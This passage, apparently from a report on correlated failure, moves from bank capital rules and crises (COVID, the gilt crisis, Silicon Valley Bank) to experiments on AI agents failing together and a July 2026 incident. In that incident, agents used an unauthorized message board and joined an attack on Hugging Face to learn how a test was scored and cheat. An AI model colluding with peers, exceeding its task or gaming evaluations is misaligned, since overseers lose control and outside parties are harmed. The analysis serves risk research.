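The Basel 2.5 multipliers rise automatically with the number of exceptions in a year. They are 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.5 for six, and 4 for ten or more. For the bank in the earlier example, six exceptions would raise the crisis charge from $156 million to $182 million. Across the US banks, higher multipliers would have added $3.3 billion, or 9 percent of the resulting total.

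US regulators first capped the multipliers at their end-2019 values, then disregarded every back-testing exception from 6 to 27 March 2020. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase caused by exceptions, as Vester and Lovegrove reported in *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions and exposure value* (2020).

The multiplier exists to penalize bad models, but regulators thought market conditions had caused the exceptions this time. To check, Abboud and colleagues ran standard models on a simple mix of shares, Treasury bonds and company bonds. The best model, which updated its volatility estimate daily, had six exceptions, and historical simulation had nine.

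The banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but this is a limited defense because all these models learn from recent data, and their risk estimates were all too low in the same weeks. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), which uses data from individual trading desks, found that exceptions in the past ten business days helped to predict new ones, especially during the crisis. If the models had made full use of the information available to them, past exceptions would not have helped to predict new ones.

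The relief also exposed a weakness in the multiplier. Regulators can enforce it when one bank's model fails, but when every bank's model fails at once, they fear that enforcing it would make banks cut lending. Banks may reasonably expect the same relief next time.

The stress test had mixed results. The Federal Reserve had published its 2020 scenario only weeks earlier:

| | 2020 stress scenario | Largest move, first quarter of 2020 |
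|---|---|---|
| US shares (S&P 500) | −26% | −34% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
| Pound against the dollar | −3% | −13% |
| Spread on top-rated five-year municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade corporate debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial mortgage securities | −44% | −12% |

The right-hand column shows the change from the highest to the lowest point within the quarter, which makes the real moves look somewhat larger. Even so, the scenario was far too mild for government bonds and currencies, but harsher than reality for corporate credit and commercial property. It also included an 11 percent rise in gold, whereas in March gold fell 12.5 percent from its peak.

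### Capital or public support?

No internationally active bank failed or needed significant public money in the first year of the pandemic. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) partly credits the reforms, since banks entered the crisis with more and better capital than in 2007. But governments also supported households and businesses on a huge scale, and central banks propped up the markets. The Committee acknowledged that the effects of the reforms and of this public support were difficult to separate.

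The best evidence for the reforms comes from comparing banks with each other. The cost of insuring a bank's debt rose less for banks with more common equity, and those banks increased their lending more, so capital seems to have helped. The comparison can't show how the whole system would have fared without public support, because every bank had it.

Support also kept many borrowers from defaulting, so the pandemic barely tested the default correlations in the capital formulas, though it was a real test of trading models.

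### Shares and bonds fall together in 2022

For about two decades before 2022, US Treasury bonds usually gained when shares fell. In 2008, for example, US shares lost 37 percent and Treasury bonds returned about 14 percent. In 2022, when central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation, shares lost 18 percent and Treasury bonds lost about 12 percent.

The reversal was a problem for rules calibrated to 2008. Abboud and colleagues note that before the pandemic, the stress year used to calculate stressed VaR almost always came from the 2008 crisis, when government bonds cushioned the fall in shares. Suppose a bank's shares and government bonds each have a VaR of $10 million. The square-root formula gives a combined VaR of $11.0 million if their correlation is −0.4, but $16.7 million if it is 0.4.

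The 2019 trading rules would have worked better, but no large banking center had them in force in 2022. Their standard formula adds up the two risk classes and requires $20 million, whatever the correlation. The formula that halves a bank's diversification credit gives $15.5 million, even if the bank still assumes a correlation of −0.4.

### The gilt crisis

The big banks' trading desks had little trouble in 2022, but British pension schemes had much more. The schemes owe payments decades ahead, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To hedge this risk, many schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy long-dated gilts (British government bonds) partly with borrowed money. Much of the borrowing is repo, in which the fund sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a set price.

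Consider a fund with £100 million of its own money and £200 million of repo, which holds £300 million of gilts that lose 20 percent when yields rise by one percentage point. After such a rise:

1. The gilts are worth £240 million. The fund still owes £200 million, so only £40 million of its own money is left.
2. Its gilts are now six times its own money, compared with three times before.
3. To get back to three, it must raise cash from its pension schemes or sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it holds.

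On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and 30-year gilt yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. Many LDI funds had to sell gilts at once, which pushed prices down and forced further sales. On 28 September the Bank of England started buying gilts, and by mid-October it had bought £19.3 billion. Its staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to the funds' forced sales.

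The tax announcement was a common shock, and the forced sales spread the damage by contagion. Each fund held some of the safest assets in Britain as part of a hedge that made sense for its own clients. Most schemes could not raise cash fast enough, but they were not becoming insolvent, because higher yields also reduced the value of what they owed.

In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set a standard requiring LDI funds to be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Under this standard, the fund in the example could hold only about £2 of gilts for each £1 of its own money. The Bank's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* describes the standard and a new facility for lending to non-banks in a crisis.

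### What firms assumed about each other

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario. It asked roughly 50 firms how they would react to the same shock, rather than testing one bank at a time. The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. Together they accounted for over 60 percent of gilt trading and an estimated 90 percent or more of the market for LDI funds that borrow.

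The scenario in the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* (2024) was a geopolitical crisis lasting ten business days, in which interest rates and credit spreads rose sharply and a hedge fund defaulted. The Bank collected firms' answers and then ran a second round that built on their behavior in the first, so one firm's reaction could change the conditions another firm faced.

Many firms had wrong expectations of each other. Funds and other non-banks planned to raise cash through additional repo, but the banks said they would generally not provide it at the start of the shock, and some might not renew existing loans. The banks had the capacity to lend but held back because they wanted to reduce risk and were worried about who might default. A borrowing plan that looked sound for one fund could therefore fail when many funds needed it.

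The gilt market held up, partly because LDI funds had larger buffers than in 2022 and their pension schemes topped up those buffers. But some schemes sold corporate bonds to raise the money. With other firms selling too, there were far too few buyers for sterling corporate bonds. The new safeguard had protected the gilt market but moved some of the selling to corporate bonds, which a test of LDI funds alone would not have revealed.

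The exercise's results depend on firms' starting positions and on what they said they would do, and regulation does not require all of the buffers that helped. Still, correlations estimated from past prices would not have revealed the banks' reluctance to lend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) covers a later, similar exercise on private markets.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life-science companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure that April. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money from investors. Most of these deposits were uninsured, and the bank invested the money largely in long-dated bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw cash.

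The bank had removed hedges that would have protected it. When its interest-rate risk exceeded its own limit, the bank changed its modeling assumptions about deposits, much as JPMorgan had switched VaR models in 2012.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. The Federal Reserve called the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank "highly correlated", because the depositors belonged to a close network of technology firms and venture capital investors, and alarm spread among them on social media. The bank's many accounts gave it much less diversification than it had assumed.

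The bank had never taken the supervisory stress test. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had raised the size threshold for the test, and after a long transition period the bank's first was due in 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have taken its first test in 2020 and one every year after that.

Taking the test would probably not have exposed the problem, because the scenarios had interest rates falling or staying low. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) and the Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023):

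| | 2022 scenario | What happened in 2022 | 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury rate | Stays near zero | Rises from near zero to about 4% | Falls to near zero |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Falls from about 1.5% to 0.75% | Rises from about 1.5% to just under 4% | Falls by nearly 3.25 points |

A bank with $100 billion of bonds that lose 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that yields rise would have lost about $14 billion on them over 2022. In the 2023 scenario, the same bonds would have gained almost $20 billion. S&P Global reported that the scenario helped large banks in the June 2023 results by raising the value of their bonds.

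Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, traced the falling rates in the scenarios to the Federal Reserve's policy on scenario design. The policy requires scenarios in which unemployment reaches at least 10 percent and house prices drop steeply, and recessions like that usually bring lower inflation and rates. The Federal Reserve included higher Treasury yields in its 2022 shock for trading books and added an inflationary shock in 2023. However, both applied only to banks with large trading businesses, and the 2023 shock did not affect capital requirements.

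Other rules from which the bank was exempt might have mattered more. Under the full liquidity requirement, it would have been about $8 billion short of liquid assets in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. Counting unrealized losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent. These effects are modest next to a $40 billion outflow in one day, and the Federal Reserve conceded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

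In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) went further, arguing that anyone could see from the bank's ordinary regulatory reports that it was probably insolvent at market prices, and that the 2018 law had nothing to do with its failure. His first claim is strong, since the bank's unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, about $15 billion, nearly equaled its equity. His second is less convincing, because the earlier rules would have made the bank design stress scenarios around its own weaknesses. However, a bank that changed its assumptions when it disliked the results might have undermined those tests too.

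Supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems before it failed. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as its peers. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. In SR 11-7's terms, supervisors had the competence for effective challenge but did not use their influence.

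In its lessons, the Federal Reserve suggested reverse stress tests and "pre-mortem" exercises, in which supervisors imagine that a bank has failed and work out why. This seems the right remedy, since losing most of its deposits at once is an obvious way for a bank to fail. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* quotes Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, blaming "the natural human tendency to fight the last war". In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios that combined inflation, recession and funding stress, according to JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*.

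### Do common rules make banks act alike?

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued since before the 2008 crisis that common rules can create correlation. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), he and several colleagues objected that VaR models treat market risk as external to banks, even though banks' own trading contributes to it.

Suppose ten banks hold similar positions and each is at its VaR limit of $10 million. If volatility doubles, each has to sell half its position. The combined sales push prices down, which raises volatility and VaR again, so the banks make the crash worse even though each is following a prudent rule.

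The gilt crisis followed this pattern closely, although the LDI funds shared a strategy and a level of borrowing rather than a regulator's model. Stress tests could cause a slower version if banks crowd into the assets that the test treats lightly. Barr also saw this danger in testing for the same risks every year. At the end of 2022, US banks had about $620 billion of unrealized losses on securities, so many banks besides Silicon Valley Bank had bet on low interest rates. Capital rules that treat government bonds as free of default risk may have encouraged that bet, but so did the surge in deposits during the pandemic.

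There is also evidence that banks' models differ a good deal. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which banks ran their models on identical hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to €34 million, partly because supervisors had set different multipliers. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016) found that standard models give similar estimates in calm markets and widely different ones in crises.

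But models can disagree about the level of risk and still put banks under pressure to sell at the same time. If one bank's VaR is $13 million, another's is $34 million and both double in the same week, both banks come under that pressure together. Differences in timing would be better evidence against Danielsson, but in March 2020 higher volatility raised VaR across the industry.

Banks' behavior that month gives more support to the defenders of common rules. The Basel Committee found that banks' positions in government bonds and repo generally held steady or grew, so banks absorbed some of the selling. This is only a partial test, because regulators had relaxed several constraints by then. Barr also cites a peer-reviewed study by Sahin, de Haan and Neretina (2020), which found that banks subject to stress tests were less exposed to common systemic risks.

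The newer trading rules will probably weaken the loop that Danielsson described. A turbulent week should raise capital requirements much less than it did under Basel 2.5, so the rules would be less likely to make banks sell at the same time. But if most banks choose the standard formula, they will all have the same reasons to prefer certain assets, and will be more likely to own the same ones when prices fall.

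## 2025–2026: what has been measured about AI agents failing together

Bank supervisors could check their rules against real crises, but the evidence on joint failure of AI agents consists mainly of a few experiments from 2025 and 2026 and one large, well-documented incident. The experiments mostly compare pairs of agents, or a small team with a single agent. None measures how often the agents in a large working fleet fail at the same time.

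### Three routes to joint failure

Besides common shocks and contagion, Nagaraj and Lee describe a third way that agents can fail together, in which they respond to one another. An agent may copy what most of the others are doing, or skip a check because another agent could do it. Agents can fail together in this way even if none of them passes anything faulty to another.

The total number of failures does not show which route caused them. Suppose that about 30 agents in a fleet of 1,000 fail on a given day. Any of these would produce that number:

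- **Common shock.** A bad update raises every agent's chance of failure to 3 percent.
- **Contagion.** Six agents fail by themselves, and each failed agent causes 0.8 further failures on average. The total is 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30.
- **Response.** Each agent's chance of failure is 0.6 percent plus 0.8 times the share of the fleet that is failing. That share settles at 0.6/(1 − 0.8), or 3 percent.

The remedy depends on how the agents come to fail together. In the contagion case, for example, cutting half the links between agents would reduce the total from 30 to 10.

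Even a thousand years of daily failure totals may not show whether agents' failures spread from one to another or have a common cause. In a model named after the mathematician George Pólya, failures spread only by contagion. Agents start work one after another each day, and the first has a 1 percent chance of failure. If it fails, the next agent's chance rises to 10.9 percent, and if it succeeds, the chance falls to 0.9 percent. In general, the chance is (0.09 + failures so far)/(9 + agents so far). The daily totals have exactly the same distribution as in a fleet whose agents never interact, but where a common cause sets a new failure rate each morning, drawn from a beta distribution.

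To separate the routes, a researcher needs either to know the order of the failures and which agents were in contact with each other, or to run an experiment that removes the contact.

### Pairs of agents on one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the most direct test of shared models. Two agents worked on the same retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a name against a watchlist, and the first handed its work to the second. Ordinary code, with no AI judge, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule.

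The first agent always ran on Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller Mistral model, or on a Google model of intermediate size. Each version covered 6,000 tasks, and the researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
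| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both would fail if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, as a share of tasks on which either fails | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| Correlation | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. Independent agents would have an odds ratio of 1. With two copies of one model, the odds of the second failing were about 11.5 to 1 after a failure and 1 to 69 after a success. The ratio in the table includes a small statistical correction.

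Failures are more correlated in the pair from different vendors than in the pair from the same vendor, but the same-vendor pair has the higher odds ratio. The smaller Mistral model fails more often than its partner, so it often fails alone, which lowers the correlation even if the two models have the same weaknesses. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, and it did not differ significantly between the two pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that using models from different vendors would reduce joint failure more than using different models from the same vendor, but they report that this prediction failed.

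In a handoff, the first agent's mistakes can cause the second's, so contagion alone might explain the results. To test this, the researchers also ran agents side by side, where neither could see the other's work. The odds ratios were still high, from 18.5 for one pair from different vendors to around 200 for some pairs of copies, so contagion is not the whole explanation.

It probably contributed, though. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the first agent with a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, which failed on 1.7 percent of tasks. The second agent still ran on mistral-small-24b, but its failure rate fell from 37 to 6 percent because it received work with fewer errors.

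The correlation of 0.92 is unsuitable for a formula for a fleet's daily failures, because both agents in a pair received the same task, whereas the agents in a fleet mostly work on different ones. The tasks also came from only six generators. A model that always failed on two of the six types would fail on about a third of all tasks, and so would every copy of it. The experiment shows what happens when copies meet the same trigger, but not how often a whole fleet would meet one. The result applies more directly to an operator who uses one copy to check another's work, since the second copy would miss most of the first one's errors.

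### Does a mixture of models help?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, are more pessimistic about mixing models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's trades over five attempts per scenario and removed the part that the price gap explained. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

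More capable pairs of models, as ranked by general benchmarks unrelated to trading, had higher correlations. Sharing a vendor made no significant difference. Capability and vendor together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The researchers estimated that averaging the decisions of an unlimited number of such models would cut the variance of these leftover trades only from 0.021 to 0.010.

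Ross and colleagues conclude that using more models from more vendors does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model cut the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven. Both experiments suggest that the vendor is a poor guide to correlation, but they support different conclusions about whether changing the model is worthwhile.

The results conflict partly because the experiments compared different things. The trading experiment only paired different models, so it didn't measure how much worse two copies of one model would be. The leftover trades are also not necessarily errors, since a sensible trader might react to a price trend. Capable models may correlate more just because their answers contain less random noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues mostly used small models that failed on more than a third of their tasks, so their result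 may not hold for stronger ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, Helm, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the wrong answers. On another, run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also does not capture how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for joint failure.

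A regression by Kim and colleagues suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on the models in the sample:

| Increase in agreement, in percentage points | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | 7.6 |

Accuracy matters far more than the company on Helm, as Ross and colleagues would expect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture both matter more than accuracy, perhaps because it lists many variants of the same open models. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so an operator who bought both would have gained almost no diversity. The researchers knew of no public link between the two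 models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection is an error.

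To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test copies of one model, different models from one vendor and models from different vendors on the same tasks, and repeat the test over several generations of models. They would also need to match the models' failure rates, for example by giving stronger models harder tasks. If the failures of different models become almost as correlated as those of copies as the models improve, Ross and colleagues are right that buying from more vendors will not help much. If a clear gap remains, mixing models is still worthwhile. I think the evidence so far is too weak to support either policy, because no experiment has yet covered both copies and a wide range of capability.

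Mixing models can't remove a common shock that comes from outside the models. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who acted at random. When traders had accurate information, adding AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors reached five to seven times those of the random traders. Each market used only one AI model, but all three models tested did badly, so a mixture would probably have done badly too.

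Adding weaker models to a mixture can also reduce its accuracy. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different models read official chemical hazard data and took a majority vote. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the other two made 7 and 30, and the vote made one. The test covered only nine substances, so it can't show whether the best model is more reliable than the vote. The vote did protect against choosing the worst model, which is useful to an operator who doesn't know which one that is.

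### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the third route. It built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 tasks which found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times.

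With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two versions of Claude Opus and 5 points or less for the other two models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

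Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they saw it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviors statistically explain 84 percent of the gap.

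That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not assign the behaviors at random and the same analysis explained much less on the news task. The results from changing the teams are more convincing. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, but giving one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a shared safety specification raised the sepsis score by 32 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

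Someone counting failed agents could miss this problem, because each coder can complete its own module correctly while the program sends patients with sepsis home. A company that ran a hundred such teams could find the same check missing from many of their programs.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. It intended each agent to work alone, but many found a way to communicate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its staff examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

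Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model.

All three routes seem to have played a part:

- **A common cause.** Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and agents on the board shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would check their work.
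- **Contagion.** Agents passed on tools and discoveries. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one agent made a breakthrough, and within hours the share was above 90 percent.
- **Response to others.** Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined partly to help their peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

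The share of agents that joined depends on which agents are counted, which is one reason not to treat 58 percent (700 of 1,200) as a measure of how strongly their failures are correlated. Among the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90 percent joined. If 20,000 agents were launched in total, the share would be only 3.5 percent.

Even the right share would not give the correlation ρ, which depends on what happens across many occasions. A single incident in which 58 percent of such agents joined an attack is consistent with very different values of ρ. It would be zero if 58 percent joined in every test, independently of each other, and about 0.58 if 58 percent joined in one test out of 100 and none joined in the rest.

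The incident also does not show what the agents would have done without the message board. METR believes that the agents together achieved things that even long-running agents could not have achieved alone, which suggests that contact made the failure more severe as well as more widespread. Replaying the incident with and without the board could test this, much as the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from its own tests.

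### One correlation, several tails

The two example fleets with a correlation of 0.10 showed that a correct correlation between pairs of agents does not determine how likely many agents are to fail together. Plausible models can give very different probabilities, for example for a very large fleet with the same correlation and the same 1 percent failure rate.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing model of dependence, in which all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. All agents therefore fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one day in 1,000, as in the earlier fleet with a common shock. On the independent days, it is practically impossible for more than half of the agents to fail.

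In the beta model, the fleet's failure rate varies from day to day, following a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The mean rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between agents is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.1 require a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. The rate then exceeds 50 percent on about one day in 22,000 (a probability of 0.000046).

The Basel lending formula is a third model, based on the normal distribution. In this model, an asset correlation R of about 0.46 gives a correlation of 0.1 between failures.

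| Chance on a given day | All-or-nothing | Basel formula | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the fleet fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 22,000 |
| More than 3 percent of the fleet fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 11 |

Under the beta model, the fleet loses more than half its agents only about once in 60 years. For smaller failures, the order of the models is reversed. No amount of data on pairs of agents could show which column is right.

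Data on larger groups of agents can narrow the estimate of how often all of them succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of one model on 717 tasks. The results for single agents and pairs put the chance that all four succeed between 50.8 and 55.7 percent. Adding the results for groups of three narrowed this to between 52.7 and 53.4 percent.

They also simulated what happens when the assumed form of dependence is wrong. They generated data for three agents whose dependence looked the same as the normal-distribution model's in every pair but differed across all three, then used that model to calculate a lower limit for the chance that all three succeed. The limit should have been correct in 95 percent of trials. It was correct in 36 percent with 250 tasks and in 1 percent with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value. An operator of 1,000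 agents can count how often three or four fail together, but failures of 500 at once are too rare to count, so the operator still has to choose a form for the tail of the distribution.

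## Stressed estimates and correlation floors applied to AI fleets

An operator of AI agents could copy two tools from bank capital rules: prescribed correlations and loss estimates based on a period of stress. They help only if they produce a number the operator can use, such as the share of a fleet that would fail together on a very bad day.

### Bank formulas rewritten for agents

In August 2026, Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board published a monograph on this question, giving their own views and not the Fed's. They think bank governance practices, such as keeping an inventory of models, apply to agents almost unchanged, but that agents have no counterpart to bank capital.

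Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula for expected loss, which multiplies the probability of default, the share lost and the amount owed. Their version multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach.

An attack raises the chance of a harmful action, the share of the damage that can't be undone, and the blast radius all at once, so multiplying their averages underestimates the average loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps each, with 3 percent of the sessions under attack. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4 to 18 percent per step, cut the share of the damage that the operator could undo from 85 to 25 percent, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. The product of the averages was $838 per session, but the true average loss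 was $1,775. Of the worst 1 percent of sessions, 98 percent were under attack.

Their central claim is that diversification, detection and reversal cannot remove the risk that a whole fleet shares, and that an operator can only prevent it by design. The claim about detection follows largely from an assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time, but the claim about diversification has a more general proof.

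### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a common shock

Their Theorem 2.4 is the earlier formula for the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet, M·p/(1 − τ) + μ. Here p is the share of days with a common shock, M the extra harm it does to each agent and μ the average harm from everything else. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agents' independent harms average out, so harm per agent is close to μ on an ordinary day and M + μ on a shock day.
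2. If shocks are no more frequent than 1 − τ, all the shock days fall in the tail that expected shortfall averages.
3. Shock days make up a share p/(1 − τ) of that tail, so the average harm in it is M·p/(1 − τ) + μ.

Nagaraj and Lee use M = 1, p = 3 percent, τ = 95 percent and μ = 0.15. The worst 5 percent of days then consist of the 3 percent with a shock, when harm is 1.15, and ordinary days for the remaining 2 percent, when harm is 0.15. Harm averages 0.75 over those worst days, compared with 0.18 over all days. In their simulation, the worst-day average settled at 0.752 in fleets of up to 2,048 agents.

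Under the theorem, an operator doesn't need to estimate how correlated the agents are, but does need to estimate how often a shock happens and how much harm it does, neither of which is easy to estimate. In the example, each percentage point added to p raises the expected shortfall by 0.2 until p reaches 5 percent, after which the shortfall stays at 1.15. An operator who knows M and μ but not p knows only that the expected shortfall is between 0.15 and 1.15.

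The figures also change if agents copy each other. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the expected shortfall doubles to 1.5. In an example with no shared model, copying rises from 10 to 60 percent on the 3 percent of days that are stressful. The expected shortfall is then 0.29, against an average of 0.17.

Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment that suggests copying among AI agents is normally limited. In it, AI traders followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals. But no experiment has tested whether agents copy more under stress.

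### The simulation of 256 agents

Nagaraj and Lee also calculated how much capital an operator would need per agent, at 99 percent confidence, for losses that capital could cover. They excluded irreversible losses.

| | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 agents with a shared model | $782 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| Expected loss, for comparison | $59 |

The fleet with a shared model needs about five times as much per agent as the independent fleet, but still 65 percent less than a single agent does. That saving is 70 percent of the independent fleet's, which does not support their view that the shared-model fleet earns essentially no diversification credit.

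The illustrative parameter that matters most here is the correlation of 0.55 between the hidden variables that determine which agents come under attack. In a very large fleet, it implies that at least 41 percent of agents are under attack in the worst 1 percent of periods. The figure would be 17 percent with a correlation of 0.2 and 67 percent with a correlation of 0.8. The simulation shows that a shared model can be expensive, but its dollar amounts therefore mean little for any real fleet.

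Testing agents one at a time will not show how correlated they are. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.8, the single agent they checked still stayed within all its own risk limits.

### Estimating failure from bad days

The counterpart of stressed VaR would be to estimate failure rates from attack campaigns, bad updates and known incidents instead of average days. In the simulated sessions, the chance of at least one harmful financial action averages 7.3 percent, but it is 4.7 percent in an ordinary session and 91 percent in one under attack.

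A bank can apply the market moves of 2008 to today's portfolio with simple arithmetic, but an operator has to run the agents, because nobody can calculate how a new model will react to an old attack. The operator would collect past triggers, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a faulty software update, and expose many copies of today's agent to each one. The share that fails is an estimate of M. Like the use of intact rows of market data in stressed VaR, this method requires no estimate of a correlation coefficient, because all the copies meet the same trigger.

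This procedure does not estimate p. Similarly, stressed VaR measures the loss in a year like 2008 without estimating how likely such a year is. Regulators could accept this because they wanted banks to survive such a year however likely it was. An operator can also avoid estimating p by assuming that the whole tail consists of shocks, which makes the expected shortfall M + μ.

Even M is hard to estimate, for three reasons.

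**There is no crisis record.** An operator may have seen "zero or one" fleet-wide events, as Nagaraj and Lee put it. Even a well-documented incident can leave M very uncertain. The share of agents that joined the July 2026 attack has three possible values, ranging from 3.5 to more than 90 percent. If each agent that joined counts as one unit of harm and the other values stay as in the example, these shares give expected shortfalls of 0.17, 0.50 and at least 0.69.

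**Operators replace models within months.** A share remains the same kind of asset 15 years after a crisis, but a new model may lack the old one's flaws and have others. Testing the new model with attacks that worked on the old one finds only known flaws. If the developer trained it to resist those attacks, a good result will make it look safer than it is.

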